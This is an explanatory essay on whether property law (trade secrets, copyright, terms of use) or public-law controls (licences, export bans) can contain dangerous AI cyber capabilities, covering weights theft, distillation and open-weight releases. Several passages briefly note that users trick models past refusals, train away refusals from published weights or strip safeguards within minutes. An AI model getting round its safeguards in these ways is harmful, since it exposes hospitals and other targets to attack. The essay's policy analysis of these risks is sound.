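# Private property rights and public-law controls as means of containing dangerous AI capabilities

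## What does it mean to contain an AI capability by law?

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in software and writing the code that exploits it. Containment means keeping a hazardous capability from people who do not already have it. This is hard because the capability is stored in a computer file, which a thief can copy and its owner can sell or publish. A rival can also imitate what the model does without access to the file.

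Two bodies of law are relevant to containing an AI capability. Private law gives a model's owner exclusive rights, which let the owner stop others from using or copying it. Public law gives the state power to forbid certain transfers or require a permit for them. The two often serve the same purpose, since owners and governments both want to catch thieves. But if the owner wants to release the model file, exclusive rights don't prevent it, while public law may.

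### Weights, access and imitation

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers that determine the output are called weights, and they are set during training on a very large number of examples. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that customising a trained model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. So whoever has the weights file has most of what the developer paid for, and can run or alter the model without asking permission.

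The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file containing its weights and serves the model remotely, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. "Open-source" implies more than open weights and is often misleading, because many developers who use the term publish the weights but withhold the training data or the code. Containment depends on access to the weights, whether or not the data and code are public.

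Remote access leaves the developer with a good deal of control. The customer sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on machines the developer chooses. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a strict version: in November 2026, OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted customers access to a model that finds and exploits security flaws. Users still find wordings that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, but the developer can at least respond.

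Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, because every copy is complete and works without the original. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to shut off. Even if a website takes the weights down, people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". However, NTIA listed size among the factors that affect how well a takedown request works. Large models tend to run in commercial data centres, so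 a court may still be able to direct an order to a data-centre operator even when it cannot find every copy.

Distillation does not require a copy of the model's weights. The imitator asks a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them, so that it acquires similar abilities. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the developer sells the answers. CNA reported that OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts at misuse, some by groups seeking to distill its models.

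### Two families of law, four questions

The most important exclusive rights here come from trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as it stays secret, and from copyright and contract. The public-law controls include export controls, permits to develop or release a model, rules on who may possess dangerous things, and classification. The word "licence" can refer to either an owner's permission to a user or the state's permission to an owner.

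Four questions separate the families.

| | Exclusive right | Public-law control |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The owner, who may enforce the right, sell it or ignore a breach | A legislature or an agency; the owner cannot opt out |
| Who is bound? | Thieves, copiers, customers under contract; never the owner | The owner as well, and often anyone who later holds the file |
| When does the law act? | Mostly after someone has copied or misused the model | Often before, through a permit requirement; afterwards, through penalties |
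| Where does it reach? | Wherever a court recognises the right and has power over the defendant | Wherever the state can enforce its order, in some cases following the item abroad |

Timing matters more for model weights than for most property, because a court can award an owner money for lost sales, but the award does not remove the file from anyone's disk. An owner can act earlier by guarding the servers and vetting customers, and a court will sometimes forbid a threatened disclosure before it happens, but these protections depend on the owner choosing to use them. A permit requirement applies whether or not the owner wants to contain the capability, but a developer in a country without one can lawfully publish the same capability.

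### A right that its holder can waive

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the clearest account of the difference. It starts from the entitlement, which is the law's decision about which of two people with conflicting interests will prevail. Suppose Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage. Marshall will get it unless the state intervenes. If the state sides with Taney, it must also decide how to protect his entitlement and whether he may trade it away.

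The law can protect an entitlement with three kinds of rule. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without consent by paying a value that a public body sets. Compulsory purchase of land and compensation after an accident both work this way. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the transfer, or attaches conditions to it, even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The same house can be covered by a property rule when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule when the government takes it for a road, and an inalienability rule when the owner is drunk and tries to sell it.

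Rose's *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'*, a retrospective from around the twenty-fifth anniversary of "The Cathedral", describes the distinction between property rules and liability rules as that article's most famous legacy. The less famous inalienability rule matters more for dangerous AI capabilities.

An exclusive right in a model is protected by a property rule, so the owner is entitled to refuse everyone access, license the model to some people, or release it to everyone for free. Anthropic, for example, gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company expected other developers to reach the same ability to build working exploits and wanted to give defenders a head start. The Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to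 hold back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its controls, and then published the weights. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported Z.ai's admission that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. Property law did not require either company to get permission, so containment lasted only as long as the owner wanted it to.

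Calabresi and Melamed explain why a state might take such a choice away from the owner. Suppose Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter. The neighbours would suffer, but there are too many of them to organise a payment to Taney not to sell. Each hopes that the others will pay, and finding out how much each would lose is expensive. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, a ban has the same effect without the cost of setting the tax. A ban also makes sense where nobody can put an acceptable figure on the harm.

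The argument carries over to model weights fairly well. A published cyber capability would harm the hospitals, firms and agencies whose systems someone later uses it to break into. They cannot bargain with the developer beforehand because they do not know they will be victims until the break-in happens, and a developer that gives its model away has no sale proceeds from which to pay for the damage. A government licensing requirement for release is an inalienability rule in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, which includes preconditions for a valid transfer as well as outright bans.

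It carries over less well in one respect. In Calabresi and Melamed's polluter example, everyone can see that the pollution does more harm than the sale is worth, but people dispute whether the same is true of open weights. AISI lists benefits of open models, including private hosting and safety research that requires the weights. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Models have become far more capable since then, but the benefits have grown too. For example, when Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that whatever the stated reason for barring a transaction, some group gains from the bar, and its gain may be the real motive. Companies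 that sell access to closed models would gain from a ban on open ones, and Anthropic, whose researchers criticised the release of GLM-5.3, is such a company. The criticism may still be right, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want the same finding from someone who is not a competitor.

### The routes by which a capability spreads

A rule against transferring a capability restrains owners who want to transfer it. Capabilities also spread without any owner's consent, and property law and public law differ in how well they can control each route.

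- Theft. Somebody inside or outside the company copies the weights without permission. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe weights as priority targets for state intelligence services. They add that the United States has made no clear commitment about how it would respond to an attack on assets that private companies own.
- Distillation. Somebody trains an imitation on the model's answers, usually while posing as an ordinary customer or a number of them.
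- Sale or licensing. The owner hands over the weights, or access to them, for money. The buyer may be someone whom the owner's government would have refused.
- Publication by the owner. The weights go to everyone at once. Owners often attach an owner's licence that forbids some uses, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes despite an express prohibition.
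- Independent development. Another laboratory reaches the same capability by its own work, having copied nothing.

When someone steals or distills a model, the owner is the injured party and has every reason to sue, so an exclusive right can help contain the capability if a court can reach the culprit. Only a public-law control can stop the owner from selling or publishing the model. An exclusive right cannot stop a second laboratory from developing the same capability independently, because that laboratory has taken nothing from the first. A public-law control can restrict that work only if the second laboratory's own government imposes the control, or if the control covers something the laboratory has to import.

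AISI's comparisons of open-weight models with earlier closed ones, on two kinds of test, indicate how fast the last route works. On 70 short tasks in subjects such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months before. On simulated networks, where a model must carry an attack through many steps on its own, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few networks, none with active defenders. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but it uses a different index, so its figure does not show that the gap has widened again since AISI's tests.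 A commentary in Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, another Chinese open model, which found it competitive on structured security tasks with closed models only a month or two older, though weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

These measurements record when a capability appeared in a downloadable file, but not whether it came from independent work, distillation or theft. They still give a rough limit on how long one country's law can contain a capability. If it reappears elsewhere within about half a year, controls on the first model give defenders about that long to repair their systems. AISI treats the gap as preparation time. Containing the capability for longer would require controls in every country with a capable laboratory.

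### Why the choice matters now

Until recently, owners' freedom to publish weights had caused little visible harm. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. So many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that month that people began to call it "Black October", and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the point at which the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. (Defenders with good tools would also produce a surge of disclosures, so the surge is better evidence of what the models can do than of the harm they have done.) Governments have started to turn to rules that owners cannot waive. In June 2026, Washington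 sent Anthropic a directive requiring a government licence for access to two of its models, and in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive abilities, and that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. The ban was still a draft when the companies made these choices, and they may have had other reasons for them.

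## What can the owner of a model legally stop others from doing?

The owner of a closed-weight model can sue someone who steals the weights, mainly under trade secret law in the United States. The same law gives the owner much less power over imitators. Copyright and patents probably don't cover weights, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

### What trade secret law covers

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue over it in federal court. Both laws use the same definitions, printed in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret, including computer code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit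 from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Closed weights fit this definition well because they are expensive to produce and rivals who lack them would pay for them. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) argues that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available for what AI companies own.

The measures only have to be reasonable. The National Law Review's *The Huawei Verdict* advises companies that this requirement often decides the case, and that they can prove they met it with nondisclosure agreements, restricted access and documented controls. When prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets, his lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the files. The jury rejected the argument, according to Infobae's *Condenan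 a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). This standard helps owners in court, but a company can satisfy a jury with safeguards that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

The owner of a trade secret can stop others from learning it only by showing misappropriation, which usually involves "improper means": theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, or breach of a duty to keep the secret. Reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent derivation are expressly lawful, so a second laboratory that trains its own model from scratch is not liable to the first.

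Distillation is harder to classify. Learning from answers that the developer sells looks much like reverse engineering, and Musser describes it that way. But an imitator that opens accounts under false names has arguably used misrepresentation, which the developer could argue is an improper means. The argument is weaker against a customer who gave a real name and only asked many questions.

A trade secret case can depend on who has to prove whether the secrets could have been obtained lawfully. Comet Technologies won $40 million from its rival XP Power, but in July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ordered a new trial. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* explains that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. In November Comet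 asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Weld (2026), in *Comet Says Ax Of $40M Trade Secret Verdict Shows Circ. Split*, reports Comet's claim that the appeals courts disagree on the issue. If the ruling stands, a developer suing in California over a suspected copy of its model cannot rely on the defendant having to prove that the developer's secrets could have been obtained lawfully.

### What a court can order

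A court can issue an injunction forbidding the defendant to use or disclose the secret, even before any disclosure if the owner proves a threat. Under the civil provisions in GovInfo, however, a judge may not bar someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". So a researcher who remembers how one laboratory trained its model can go to work for another. In exceptional cases, where an injunction would be unfair, the judge may let the defendant keep using the secret for a royalty, which would compensate the owner of a dangerous model but would not contain its capabilities.

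The owner can also recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, plus up to twice that sum if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

For a stolen weights file the most useful order is an ex parte seizure, which a judge grants without first hearing the defendant. Its purpose is to prevent the "propagation or dissemination" of the secret. A federal officer takes the property, the court keeps any storage device off the internet, and a hearing follows within seven days unless the parties agree to another date. Congress made the order hard to get, however. The circumstances must be extraordinary, and the owner has to show, among other things, that:

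- the defendant would evade an ordinary court order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned;
- the defendant actually has the secret;
- the defendant probably used improper means to get it, or conspired to.

Judges have often refused to order ex parte seizures. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) collects decisions in which they thought an ordinary restraining order was enough, including one in which a Florida court declined to order the seizure of a defendant's personal laptop. The most widely cited seizure came in *Mission Capital v. Romaka*. According to Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials*, the defendant had dodged service of an earlier order five times, failed to appear at a hearing and lied about deleting the data. Someone with that much time could have uploaded a model's weights to many places.

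The statute requires the judge to weigh the harm to the owner if the seizure is refused against the harm that the seizure would do to the defendant and third parties. It does not expressly count harm to future victims of a cyberattack as a reason to grant the seizure, though a judge might act faster if the file were a model that could hack into hospital computer systems.

### Copyright and patents

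Copyright would be more useful than trade secrecy after a leak because publication does not end copyright. An owner with a copyright in the weights could sue people who copied them from the internet, even if they had never dealt with the owner.

Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because it requires a human author. Musser reasons that weights fail this test because a mathematical training process produces them, whereas people write ordinary code. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts could also view weights as purely functional, since they are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, the design and the training goals, and that the weights express those choices. But Henderson and Lemley think weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable,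 and a developer would be unwise to rely on copyright until a court has accepted its argument.

If copyright does not cover model weights, the owner cannot use a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the ordinary way to get a leaked file removed from websites, because the notice has to assert a copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect limited help from that act or from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The developer probably does hold copyright in the software its engineers wrote to train and serve the model, but that gives little protection if a thief can run the weights on other software.

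Unlike trade secrecy and copyright, a patent binds people who make the same invention independently, so in principle it could slow a second laboratory. But it protects an invention, not a set of numbers such as a model's weights. Musser explains that an AI technique qualifies only if the applicant can define it specifically and it is more than an abstract idea such as the description of a new algorithm. He adds that most progress comes from better data, more computing power, management and know-how, none of which is easy to patent. The more basic problem for containment is that the applicant has to explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the explanation. A laboratory that patented a method for training a model to attack networks would therefore disclose the method to people the patent can't stop from using it.

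### Terms of use

Developers try to make up for weak property rights with contracts. Their terms of use commonly prohibit activities such as spreading disinformation or training a competing model on the model's answers. Confidentiality agreements also bind employees by contract, and according to The National Law Review, a breach of contract can be easier to prove than misappropriation.

A contract binds only the parties who made it. Henderson and Lemley use a term from land law, where some restrictions "run with" a property and bind each new owner. Terms of use do not run with a model's output. If a customer posts a million answers online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can collect them and train a model on them. The developer's only claim is against the customer, if it can identify who that is.

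Even the customer may have a defence. Some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, so doubt about whether copyright applies also makes the contract harder to rely on. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against competition are weaker still, because antitrust law and other public policies weigh against enforcing them. This is a problem for containment, since the ban on training competing models is the term that addresses distillation.

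As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, though good test cases existed. The licences of popular image generators prohibited sexual images of real people made without consent, and users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, a public official, sued operators of websites that used open models to make such images. Developers had only suspended accounts. Suspension is useful because it takes effect at once and needs no judge, but it works only on someone who needs the developer's servers.

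Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should not uphold these terms, because enforcement would discourage honest research, restrain competition, and in effect give companies a copyright that Congress never granted. They accept that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent misuse, and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### Following one stolen file

Suppose an engineer copies a closed model's weights onto a private drive and sells the copy to a broker. The broker renames the file and posts it on a file-sharing network, where it looks like any other open-weight release. A student then downloads and uses the model.

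The engineer broke a duty of secrecy, so the owner can ask for an injunction, damages and perhaps a seizure, and prosecutors can charge him. The broker is liable too, because acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the buyer "knows or has reason to know" that someone obtained it improperly. But to seize the broker's copy, the owner would have to show that the broker used improper means or conspired to do so, for instance by commissioning the theft.

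Under this test, the student did not misappropriate the weights by downloading them, because she did not know, and had no reason to know, that they were stolen. A court therefore could not order a seizure against her.

The owner can try writing to the student. Liability for using a trade secret depends on what the user knows at the time of use, so she may have to stop using the weights once she has read the letter. But this works only if the weights are still a trade secret. A judge might well find that they are if a dozen people downloaded the file before the network removed it. Once the file has spread widely among people who could profit from it, the information is generally known and the right has lapsed. The owner can still sue the engineer and the broker for what they did while the weights were secret, but it has no trade secret or contract claim, and probably no copyright claim, against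 the student or anyone who downloads the file after her.

News reports of the theft do not help the owner either. They give later downloaders reason to know where the file came from, which would make those downloaders liable. But more people also learn from them where to find the file, so it stops being secret sooner.

### Prosecution and the Ding case

The threat of prison may deter a thief who could never pay damages. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, but the prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

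Ding, who joined Google in 2019, was tried for both offences. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The prosecutors' account does not mention model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence.

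In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned much of that result, throwing out the espionage counts but keeping the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, intended to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes as a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property.

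The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department used a 2023 law against trade secret theft to sanction his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four others, including the start-up investor MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Google could neither have imposed nor waived these sanctions, because they are a public-law measure.

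The case shows that prosecutors will pursue the theft of an AI company's secrets, and that a jury can follow the evidence. But the process was slow. More than three and a half years passed between the first upload and the verdict, and Ding had the files throughout the first year and a half. The prosecution of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, took longer. The government announced charges in 2019, and in November 2026 a jury convicted the company of conspiring to steal trade secrets but acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Associated Press' *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei is Guilty of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets* (2026). Huawei expects to appeal.

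### The case for relying on owners

Property law protects only owners who guard their secrets, so it still gives developers a reason to spend money on locks, logs and vetting before anything goes wrong. It also makes that spending worthwhile, because a developer that could not stop a thief from competing with it would gain less from building the model.

Trade secret law also does not require a regulator to decide which capabilities are hazardous or to keep a list of them up to date as new models appear, because the definition of a trade secret covers any valuable weights that the owner keeps secret. The developer knows its own systems, so it will usually notice a theft before an official does, and it can sue without involving an agency. If it is unwilling to sue or cannot afford to, the Attorney General can seek an injunction or prosecute.

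The argument about incentives is the strongest of these, but it does not hold where the danger is greatest. A developer will pay for security only up to the value of what it expects to lose, which excludes the damage a stolen model does to other people. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially, and for governments to share classified intelligence with laboratories, because hostile states pose threats that no single company can handle. A lawsuit would add little deterrence against a hostile state. Damages and injunctions work on a defendant whom the owner can identify, bring before a court and force to pay or obey, and the owner can usually do none of these things to an intelligence service that copies the weights.

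## Why does ownership not prevent an owner from releasing the weights?

An owner who gives away its own weights violates nobody's property right. The argument against relying on ownership for containment runs as follows:

1. A right to keep people out includes a right to let them in. A landowner may fence a field, and may also take the fence down.
2. An owner deciding whether to publish compares its own gains with its own losses. These are mostly money, though reputation and conviction count too.
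3. If someone misuses the published model, most of the harm falls on strangers, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. The owner pays for little of it, so the harm carries little weight in the comparison.
4. Publication is permanent, so an owner that later finds it underestimated the harm cannot correct the mistake.

So an owner will sometimes publish a model that does more harm than good, though some owners have held back out of conscience or caution.

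The owner pays for little of the harm partly because misuse is hard to trace. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, explains that people can run published weights on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. The victim of a cyberattack will rarely learn which model the attacker used. If she does, she still has to persuade a court that the developer should pay for the attacker's crime.

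### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer owns a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The figures are invented. If the developer publishes the weights, it expects to earn $300 million from products that sell better when the model is free, such as hosting and support, but to lose $200 million in fees for access to the closed model. Criminals would use the published model to do an expected $2 billion of harm to other people, and the developer expects courts to make it pay 1% of that, or $20 million.

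| | Earned by publishing | Access fees given up | Expected liability | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300m | $200m | $20m | $80m |
| Harm to others doubles to $4bn | $300m | $200m | $40m | $60m |
| Stronger exclusive right | $300m | $290m | $20m | −$10m |

In the starting case the owner gains $80 million by publishing, so it publishes. If the harm doubles, strangers lose another $2 billion and the owner loses another $20 million, so it still publishes. With liability at 1%, the expected harm would have to exceed $10 billion before the owner lost money by publishing.

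The last row shows the effect a stronger exclusive right can have. If the law made it easier to stop distillation, for example, customers would have fewer cheap imitations to turn to, and the closed model might earn $290 million. Publishing would then leave the owner $10 million worse off, so the owner would keep the model closed. The harm to others is still $2 billion, as in the starting case, and the owner's decision changed because access became more valuable. The $20 million of liability does affect the decision, but only because the other two sums are now nearly equal. At $310 million in access fees, the owner would keep even a harmless model closed. The protection is also fragile, because if a rival publishes a comparable model, customers leave, access fees fall, and publishing may become profitable again even though the exclusive right is as strong as before.

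A law that made the owner pay for all $2 billion of the harm would stop the release if the owner expected courts to enforce it. But such a law would change liability and leave ownership as it was. It would also work only if victims could prove which model had hurt them and the developer had enough money to pay.

The owner ignores benefits to others as well as harms. Universities, small firms and hospitals gain from a free model. In the starting case, the release does more good than harm if benefits to others exceed $1.9 billion. This figure leaves out liability, which only moves money from the owner to the victims. An owner can therefore also make the mistake of keeping a model closed when publishing it would do more good than harm.

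### What owners have chosen

Meta has reversed its policy on releasing weights twice, and no change in property law prompted either reversal. It championed open weights early on with its Llama models, then turned to closed models, including Muse Spark, after reorganising its AI work. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a move that Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* describes as "a return of sorts". *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) reports that Glimmer is a compressed version of Muse Spark 1.2 that runs on a single consumer graphics card, and that Meta said it would eventually publish the main weights of Spark 1.2 too.

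Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave political reasons for the change, arguing that a few companies should not control very powerful AI and that American developers should compete with the Chinese ones that lead in open models. Companies can also have a commercial reason to give models away. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls it commoditising a complement, in which a company makes one product free or cheap so that people buy more of another. The free operating system Linux, for example, became a foundation for Android and for much of the cloud-computing business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving a model away than a company that sells access to models.

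Meta also plans to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This could restrain a chief executive who is eager to release the weights. But Meta would be making the rule for itself, and a later board could drop it.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed. A company that depends on access fees would have a commercial reason to do this, since it would lose few paying customers by giving away a weaker model. Concern about misuse would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from it which reason mattered more.

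By the same arithmetic, an owner might as well publish an old model once customers have moved on to a newer one, because the old model then earns little. Yet the leading American laboratories mostly keep their older models closed. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy memo from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes this partly to fear of distillation. If so, the laboratories are containing the old models' capabilities as a side effect of protecting their newer products, much as in the last row of the table.

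One owner's restraint achieves little when several companies have the same capability, because the company most willing to publish decides for all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, and Forkast reported that its weights were scheduled for release about eleven days later. Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated it roughly level with the best publicly available models of early 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable, a closed Anthropic model, on an industrial scale. If he is right, keeping Fable closed protected its abilities only until Moonshot had imitated them and could decide for itself whether to publish. Özcan and colleagues had described the general problem a year earlier, noting that one company can freely publish a model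 that another considers too dangerous to release.

Stout instead thinks the Moonshot allegations show a failure in the security of Anthropic's access service, "not a leak caused by open weights", and that the developer is best placed to notice suspicious accounts and patterns of questions. He also worries that if governments restrict open models while tolerating weak security at closed ones, they will protect incumbents from the consequences of their carelessness. This is a good reason to make developers guard their services, but once an imitator has its own model, the original developer cannot stop it from publishing that model unless it can win a lawsuit in time.

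Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is the best example for those who would trust owners to contain dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* recounts that the company warned in April 2026 that the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave up revenue by turning away customers who would have paid for access, which is better evidence that it was worried about harm than its keeping the weights private, since that fitted its ordinary business.

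However, restricted access can also be a commercial advantage. Members of Project Glasswing, the group that uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, received exclusive access to the preview model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. According to the same analysis, AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting access.

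### The July 2026 letter for open weights

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, and some officials considered restricting open-weight models, but much of the industry objected. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position. The letter asked the government to let owners decide whether to release their models,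 and signing it did not commit OpenAI to publish anything.

The economic case for open weights is that they let a company build on an advanced model without training one or paying a frontier developer for every task. More companies can then compete, prices fall, and customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

The signatories assume that attackers will have advanced AI whatever the law says, so they argue that defenders need models of similar ability. More people can examine an open model and find its flaws. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure does a great deal of damage. Stout adds that billions of devices need protection and that most of their owners will never pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription. The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and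 that modified versions are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never sought a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for at least some uses, increase competition. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with easily available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release.

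Both sides have money at stake. AI Central's *Cui Bono* counted more than 270 signatories within two weeks, including chipmakers and cloud providers, which gain when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic gains if governments restrict open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

The security case for openness is most convincing for ordinary software, where defenders can often fix a flaw and send out the fix within days of finding it. It is much weaker for biology, for the reason Amodei gives. Even if most open releases help defenders, an owner might not recognise a model that doesn't, or might release it anyway. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model under any circumstances. A government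 could follow the signatories' advice for nearly every model and still want to decide whether a few can be released.

### Licences and safeguards after publication

An owner that publishes its weights may try to keep some control over their use. It can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Many owners do not try to restrict use. Muse Glimmer came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. According to the Manhattan Institute memo, 81% of Chinese open releases with more than 20 billion parameters carry this licence or the similarly permissive MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

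If a licence forbids misuse, the owner can probably enforce it only as a contract, which does not bind a stranger who got the file from someone else. The owner would also have to discover the misuse and want to sue. A licence may still influence an established company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but it will not deter someone who is already risking prison to extort money from a hospital.

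The difference from a closed model is large. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said the disruption would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA pointed out that these hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available. Open models were much weaker then, so the hackers' choice is weak evidence of what attackers would choose now.

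Users can also remove the built-in safeguards from a published model, sometimes in only minutes, according to Tech Policy Press. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to a new task, and that standard tests often miss the change.

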